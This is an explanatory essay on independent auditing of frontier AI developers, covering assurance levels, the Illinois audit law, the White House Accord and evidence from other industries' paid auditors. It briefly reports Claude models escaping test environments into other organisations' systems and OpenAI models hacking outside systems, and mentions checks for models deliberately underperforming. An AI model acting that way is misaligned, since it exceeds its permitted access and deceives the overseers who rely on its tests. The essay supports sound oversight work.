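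### Why auditors need to look beyond the model

An auditor can learn a lot about the CV tool from its results, but frontier developers make many of their riskiest decisions before any customer sees a product, and they use some of their models only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should assess the company as a whole. Auditors would use non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the growth of this work, but their argument about scope is sound.

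Suppose outside testers find that a developer's chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. They may be right about the chatbot and still give a misleading picture of the company:

- The developer may also run an internal research model with fewer safeguards and broader permissions, which the testers never saw.
- Engineers may change the product after the test, for example by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool.
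- The model may refuse to plan an attack in a chat, but carry one out when other software feeds it the work in small steps.
- The public service may be secure while the computers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters.

Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors", because the assessor treats one part of the company as if it were the whole. The last risk is real, since at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

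Events in 2026 support the argument for auditing developers as well as their finished products. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who examined only the finished product would have had no reason to look at those environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor needs decision records and interviews with staff to check a claim like that.

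Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. They include hardware because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a developer can account for only 90% of its computing time, the other 10% might reflect idle machines, poor records or an undisclosed training run.

The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out broader effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

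### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary a lot in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
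| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision and incident records; staff across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
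| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

For example, a developer might claim that it tested a new model for dangerous biological skills and found few. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests but rely largely on the company's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed, and confirm that customers were getting the model they had examined. At AAL-3, they would follow training and release decisions as they happened. At AAL-4, they would assume that the company might be lying and check its hardware and records for deception. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as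 verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. It describes only AAL-1 as achievable as of January 2026. It expects AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, and suggests that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if the research is funded.

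Brundage and colleagues based the levels on practice in other industries and their own judgement about AI, not on measured detection rates. Someone could measure those rates by planting known faults in a developer's records and counting how many each kind of audit found. Until then, the levels are most useful as labels, so that a reader who sees "AAL-1" knows the auditor did not try to catch a company hiding something.

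### How outsiders have assessed frontier models so far

At the end of 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few worked with early versions or private information. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models before release, and in some cases saw the models' written reasoning and internal documents. They found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

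Assessors have also begun to review developers' safety work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. A rival has the expertise and a motive to find faults, but it may be lenient with a company that will assess it in return.

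These assessments examine a system at one point in time, and those at AAL-1 typically take a few weeks. Companies often update their systems afterwards without letting the assessors examine them again. Companies also hire assessors under confidential contracts, and some model reports mention outside testing without naming the testers or explaining their methods. Readers often can't tell whether an assessor had three days or three months, or which tests the company declined to allow.

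Developers support outside assessment on terms they set. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, treats it as a supplement to developers' internal work. This approach makes sense for technical advice, because a company knows where it lacks expertise. It works less well as a check on the company, which need not invite outsiders into areas where it expects bad results.

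### What Illinois will require

Illinois SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to undergo independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to mandate such audits. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an audit.

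The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its audit requirement applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier models as those whose abilities are within a year of the best systems, because ability is more closely related to risk than computing power is. The state's definition is easier to apply, but it misses developers that build very capable models with less computing power.

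The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. An auditor under this law would have no duty to check whether a chatbot discriminates or makes lonely people dependent on it.

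From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it handles ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

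#### The auditor and the evidence

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. (The next section covers whether such rules are enough to keep a paid auditor honest.) The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act doesn't require the auditor to hold a licence or accreditation, so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent.

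A developer must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews or direct access to the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer might reply that "materials" means documents.

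The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework and publication duties. It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protection for whistleblowers, which are elsewhere in the Act. Auditors will still see part of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must explain how it identifies and responds to them.

#### The report

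The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve its compliance. The auditor assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people with real authority in charge. The report also names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and explains their methods and what kind of information they saw. The Act doesn't set an assurance level, but readers should be able to work one out from the methods and the kind of information used.

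Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still give them a redacted version, so the auditor may know more about the company than the state does. A later section covers what companies may redact.

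The Act requires the developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report, so a developer that hires a firm late in 2028 might not publish one until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* suggests that companies consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

Illinois will at least know whose audits to look for, because from January 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. New York City has no such list for hiring tools.

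### What "substantial compliance" does and doesn't establish

The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, but the developer decides what the framework promises. Suppose a developer's framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Its new model completes 34%. The developer could respond in several ways:

| Response | Likely audit finding |
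|---|---|
| Adds the stronger safeguards before release | Complies |
| Releases the model without them | Material deviation |
| Raises the threshold to 40%, publishes the change with a justification, and releases the model without them | Complies |
| Tests again with fewer attempts per task, gets 26%, and releases the model without them | May comply, if the framework doesn't fix the number of attempts |

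In each of the last three responses, the developer releases the same model with the same safeguards, but the auditor might object to only one of them. The Act gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so the public might not see the new 40% threshold until after the release. The auditor must recommend ways to improve compliance, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether 40% is a safe threshold.

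The Act doesn't define "substantially", which adds to the uncertainty. If a company skipped its safety review for 1 release out of 12, an auditor might reasonably find substantial compliance, but that finding would offer little reassurance if the release was the company's most powerful model. The report must describe material deviations, so readers should at least learn about a lapse that serious.

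A favourable report would still mean that someone outside the company had compared its published promises with internal records and found that the tests, reviews and security measures took place more or less as described. At present the public has to take the company's word for most of this. A developer that weakened its framework would also have to do so openly and give a reason, which journalists and rivals could criticise.

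It also makes sense to let developers write the details, because a threshold that legislators chose in 2026 could be useless by 2028. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so auditors could apply outside criteria once good ones exist and developers adopt them. But most methods for testing frontier models are still drafts, and the Act doesn't require developers to accept any particular one.

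The penalties are modest. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues give roughly the same amount as the lowest price for an AAL-2 audit, so a company that cared only about money would gain little from paying for a thorough audit the first time. A bad audit report carries no penalty in itself. The attorney general would have to sue over the failure it described, and nobody else can sue under the Act.

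### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. A company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

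These layers cover much of what Brundage and colleagues want from an organisational audit, including risks during training. But the Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu.

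The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

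Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards the auditors would check. This could be useful if the auditors help expose gaps early, but an auditor that helps design the controls will later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for leaving open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the Accord does leave these questions open. She also argues that auditors need the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence.

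Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to the board, with no provision for publishing them. A company could keep every promise in the Accord without the public learning what its auditor found.

The Accord leaves room for later laws. If Congress made the Accord law, developers might try to use the federal rules to comply with the Illinois Act. The Act allows this only if the federal rules include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York have similar provisions but don't require audits.

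### Other ways to organise the checking

The US government also tests some models before release. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the government had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August, officials showed companies a draft framework for vetting models. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the details, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify hiding which risks the tests cover or what officials do when a model fails.

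Another proposal is for governments to license independent verification organisations. Fathom, an American non-profit, is among its supporters. Private bodies would apply for a licence, develop detailed tests and verify developers that chose to take part. Verified developers would get some legal protection if they were later sued over harm their AI caused. This protection could attract companies that would ignore a voluntary scheme without it. But a lax verifier could do more damage than none, because if it missed a serious danger, the people harmed might find it harder to win compensation.

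The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. They cover the evaluator's independence, access and openness about the work. An evaluation could meet these conditions and still find that a model is dangerous. Evaluators can cite the standard when a company offers poor terms, such as only three days for the work and a confidentiality clause. This is especially useful if several evaluators refuse the same terms.

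| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who can refuse | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The state sets the topics, and the developer sets its own thresholds | No developer that the Act covers | Publication of the deviation, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| White House Accord | Each company | Any company | The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem; there is no legal penalty |
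| Licensed verification | The licensed body, under government supervision | Any developer willing to go without the legal protection | The developer doesn't get the protection, or loses it |
| Federal testing before release | The government, in an unpublished framework | Any developer | Not public |
| AEF-1 | The evaluators' own forum | The developer or the evaluator | The evaluation can't claim to meet the standard |

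Only Illinois bars developers from refusing an audit and attaches a legal penalty to failure. But the Illinois auditor applies thresholds that the developer chose, whereas a government tester or a licensed verifier could apply the same test to every company. A stronger scheme would combine the compulsory audit with outside criteria. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that private auditors do the work while public authorities set minimum requirements and supervise the auditors. They doubt that governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology if they did all the auditing themselves.

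Critics think audits are too weak on their own. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Audits don't rule out any of these, and an auditor's records would help a court or regulator. But a signed report could make the public less likely to demand stronger rules.

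### Secrecy, scarce auditors and the speed of release

Developers have good reason to worry that an audit will expose their secrets. An auditor who sees model weights, security plans or research methods could leak them, and the damage would be hard to undo. A firm that audits several developers might also pass ideas from one to another.

Other industries already manage this risk. Before a merger, companies let a small "clean team" study confidential information, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors of AI could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Researchers are developing systems that would let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial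 use.

A developer could also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse auditors access. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over access, and that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses without good reason. The Illinois Act provides no mediator. However, auditors check compliance with the same section that requires developers to give them access, so they could report a refusal as a deviation.

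The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. If each of the six companies in the Accord needed a team of ten for half a year, the audits would take 30 person-years of work annually, which isn't much for a large accounting firm. But the auditors would need skills that the developers are also hiring for, and would have to be independent of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would protect independence but worsen the shortage at first. They also suggest that a lead auditor assemble specialists from several organisations, so that no single firm needs experts in biology, hacking and corporate governance. The Illinois Act allows this. Even so, six companies looking for auditors before the same New Year deadline may have to accept whoever is available.

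The cost of an audit should be less of an obstacle for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would be a much heavier burden for a small developer, and Desai warns against making audits so expensive that smaller firms can't take part.

Audits could also delay releases, including safety improvements. As with slow product certification, an audit could finish after newer models are in use. Requiring a full audit before each release would delay the company's work, while auditing only one model a year would leave most models unchecked.

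Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could review governance and security once or twice a year, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the product for changes in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. The yearly audit in Illinois suits parts of a company that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release. If a model came out the week after the auditors left, the public would have to rely on the developer to follow the procedures the auditors had checked.

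## Can assessors paid by the companies they assess be trusted?

A company that hires its own assessor can pick a lenient one, drop a strict one and limit what the assessor sees. Evidence from other industries shows that assessors hired this way can end up reporting whatever suits the client. The best evidence also shows that their reports become much more accurate when someone else chooses and pays the assessors and checks their work.

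A company can raise its chance of a favorable assessment by choosing among honest firms. Suppose the maker of the CV tool asks three firms for an informal opinion before hiring one, and each independently has a 40% chance of finding the tool acceptable. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The company then hires one that finds the tool acceptable, and the supermarket never hears about the other two.

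Assessors paid by the companies they assess have a reason to keep those companies happy. Many AI assessors are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes how they can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. An assessor in that position may expect a critical report to put its next contract at risk. Developers also choose when to bring assessors in and how deep the work goes, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025).

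Existing AI rules limit assessors' conflicts of interest, but the company being assessed still chooses and pays the assessor. New York bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, and ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an audit firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose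 its certification.

Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories. About half stayed in the usual system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool.
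- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', from $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

In the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

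The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the trial. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, preset fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research.

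The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy. Factories had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the water or power of about one in ten of them in the year before the trial.

These results apply best to audits like New York's. A second auditor with the same hiring records should get the same impact ratio, so a re-check would reveal a false ratio. But New York sets no minimum ratio, so an employer would have less to fear from an accurate bad result than a factory owner in Gujarat would.

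The results apply less well to assessments that depend on judgement. The two security assessors in Huang and colleagues' study gave the same score in only 60% of cases, and paying assessors for agreement would penalise honest differences. Randomly assigning assessors also works better with hundreds of similar factories than with six frontier developers, each of which needs an assessment team with rare skills.

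### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Voluntary certification can also suffer from adverse selection, which means that the companies that most need to look trustworthy may be the keenest to get a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy.

Edelman checked about half a million popular websites against lists of seal holders and data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for spam, spyware and scams. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it, but 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.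 The difference remained when he looked only at complex sites, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe seldom punished the companies it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, but examined them more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 sites, or 1.0%, were untrustworthy. Three cases are too few to prove that its members were more trustworthy than uncertified sites, but the result suggests that a certifier can charge its clients and still avoid TRUSTe's problem. However, BBBOnLine's programme didn't grow. It had a backlog, issued 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

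TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Its rules mostly concerned privacy policies, so it could also fairly have said that it did not certify sites' practices on spam and spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

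Buyers of AI may wrongly assume that careful vendors are the ones that seek a voluntary certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, when a vendor with a weak product may have more to gain from one. This adverse selection matters less where the law requires every company to have an audit, as in Illinois, because a company can't choose whether to take part.

### A notified body that missed industrial silicone

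The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone. *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (Protard and Lough, 2021) reports that more than 300,000 women received implants that PIP made in the ten years up to 2010. The implants carried a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body.

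For products of this kind, the notified body examined the design, approved the manufacturer's quality system and returned to check that the manufacturer was following it. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that an EU court ruled in 2017 that the law imposed no general duty to make unannounced inspections. Courthouse News reported that notified bodies also didn't have to examine the devices or the manufacturer's business records under the ruling, but had to investigate once evidence of a problem appeared.

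National courts then disagreed about whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was liable. A court in Versailles found in January 2021 that the company had not breached its duty of care, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, but four months later a court in Paris found it negligent. In Germany, more than 240 decisions went against the claimants, and the last claim ended in 2023 (TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023)). The company maintains that no notified body could have detected the fraud.

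PIP chose and paid its certifier, but the case doesn't prove that the fee caused the failure. A publicly funded certifier could also have missed the silicone if it examined only what the manufacturer showed it. One scandal also isn't enough to estimate how often notified bodies fail.

The implant case is still the closest of the three examples to the EU's AI Act, which gives notified bodies similar work. A provider's file may look perfect while customers get a different product, and swapping a model is much easier than changing the filling of an implant. An AI assessor should therefore test the product that customers use, ideally without telling the company when.

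### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness | Use in AI schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for leniency | Needs many auditors with similar skills | None in New York, Illinois or ISO certification |
| Common pool | The auditor's income no longer comes from the client | Somebody must collect and manage the money | None in New York, Illinois or ISO certification |
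| Fixed fee | Auditors can't win work by cutting corners on price | Hard to set for audits of very different sizes | Illinois bars payment by result but sets no fee |
| Random re-checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | Repeats part of the work and exposes secrets to more people | Accreditation assessors watch some ISO audits |
| Liability | Careless auditors pay for the harm | Slow, uncertain lawsuits and costly insurance | ISO certifiers need insurance or similar cover |
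| Rotation | Auditor and client have less time to grow close | Each new auditor must learn the system | New York doesn't require it |
| Accreditation | Keeps out certifiers that are not competent | Takes time, and the client still pays | Available for ISO/IEC 42001; AIUC runs its own version |
| Professional register | A bad auditor could lose the right to practise | Needs agreed skills and a body that disciplines members | Britain is working on the foundations |
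| Protection for independent researchers | Outsiders can test without the company's permission | Attackers may pose as researchers | None in New York's law |

AI schemes have relied mostly on accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules. Gujarat already had certified auditors, rotation and the threat of decertification, but 29% of readings were still false. ISO's accreditation system supervises certifiers more closely than Gujarat supervised its auditors, but clients still choose and pay their certifiers.

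Duflo and colleagues think their remedies depended on one another. An auditor on a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the work. Re-checks would have less effect if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in clients. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring honestly. An AI scheme that adopts only the cheapest remedy may therefore achieve very little.

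The whole package is expensive. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly 90% higher than the average price factories had been paying, not counting the cost of re-checks. But much of what factories had paid for was invented readings, so comparing the prices alone makes the old system look like better value than it was.

Re-checks work best on auditors with many clients. If a regulator re-checks a random fifth of all audits, a firm that falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. A firm that falsifies audits for a single frontier client has only a 20% chance each year. For frontier developers, a public body could choose the auditor from a shortlist and collect the fee. The developer could then no longer reward a favorable report, and the public body would not have to pick at random among firms with very different skills.

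Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes when those mistakes are negligent. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its seal at all, so such liability would have been a real change. However, the implant cases suggest that victims could wait years for a ruling and that courts in different countries could rule differently. Small AI assessors might also be unable to afford insurance.

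Independent researchers don't depend on a contract that the company could cancel. But companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of testing that finds faults, and a researcher who does it anyway may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Legal protection for good-faith testing would cost far less than an audit. Researchers would still see only the public version of the product, however, so they could not replace an auditor who sees internal records. In New York, academics and the State Comptroller, none of them hired by the employers, produced much of the evidence that audits were weak.

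Some auditors think the field is spending too much effort on independence rules. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that accountants settled most of these questions long ago in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. The standard requires auditors to be independent, competent and sceptical, and to judge claims against suitable criteria. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the EU to use this approach in its audits of large online platforms. Brown says accounting firms checked the platforms' procedures well but lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

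He is probably right about the missing criteria. But ISAE 3000 allows the audited company to commission the work, and professional duties have not removed the conflict of interest in finance. In 2002, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the reform that followed did not include it. More usefully, ISAE 3000 also allows a regulator to commission the audit.

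### Who would do the work?

Each of these remedies requires enough competent assessors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply them. Some wanted technical standards for consistency, while others had found that standards narrowed what they could examine.

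The interviewees supported certifying individual assessors but disagreed about who should certify them, and some doubted that certification would make practice more consistent. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modules, so that auditors of hiring tools and of medical software could share a core qualification and then specialise. The fifteen interviews suggest that a register of assessors would be premature until its members agree on what to test, though so small a sample can't establish what the whole field thinks.

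Britain has the most developed plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. That averages roughly £1.9 million each, and a company of that size could hardly afford to lose a client that paid $1 million for a frontier audit. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of the market. If it removes the barriers to adopting AI, the government thinks the whole market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035.

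According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the government found that the main difficulties were uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and how fast AI changes. The government promised a group to professionalise the work, a skills framework, guidance on what information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund.

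Progress has been slow. The group, a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, started in June 2026 for a one-year term. Its members include the national accreditation and standards bodies, and it is working on a voluntary code of ethics (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). A year after the roadmap, the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards (techUK, *One year on*, 2026). The fund had led to a new Centre for AI Measurement, which was collecting evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026).

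None of the four actions changes who chooses or pays the assessor. A voluntary code may help honest assessors resist pressure from a client, but lenient assessors can decline to sign it.

Assessors also need customers. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, finds that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand for external assurance, but that demand remains too low. The group expects insurers to help eventually, but they need reliable assessments before they can price the risk, so they can't create the market by themselves. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, so insurers have little reason to ask about harms for which nobody can sue.

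More demand wouldn't necessarily produce better audits. The law in Gujarat gave auditors a steady supply of customers, many of whom wanted a cheap report that showed compliance.

### A first attempt at a common procedure

Equally honest assessors can reach different conclusions if they use different methods, and a client can take advantage of that. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype procedure built at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor first uses a table to establish who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews those people with a set list of questions, scores the system and how they built it against a rubric of good practice, and uses a template to write a report with recommendations.

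The researchers tried the procedure on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the procedure was comprehensive, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. In the trials, assessors needed some flexibility, and the timing of an assessment mattered.

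Kim and colleagues ran both trials themselves, so the results don't show how well other assessors would use the procedure. The six experts gave opinions on it without running a full assessment. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A consultant paid by the company could qualify, so the procedure needs separate rules on who hires and pays the assessor.

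### When an independent assessment is useful

An assessor can be completely independent and still examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes three ways a badly designed scheme could fail. These imply that a good scheme should examine the mechanisms that create the most serious risks, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than it protects AI companies.

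Existing schemes meet these conditions unevenly. CDT considers New York's law too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. The Illinois audits do not fully meet the second condition because they cover only catastrophic risks. Licensed verification could fail the third if a lenient verifier's approval shielded a developer from lawsuits.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) had earlier recommended matching an assessor's independence to the purpose of the assessment. A software company that wants to find faults in an early version of its CV tool can sensibly pay a consultant who knows the product well. If it wants to use the results to persuade the supermarket, it needs an assessor whose income doesn't depend on the findings. In both cases, CDT wants assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

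## What assessment results have to be made public now?

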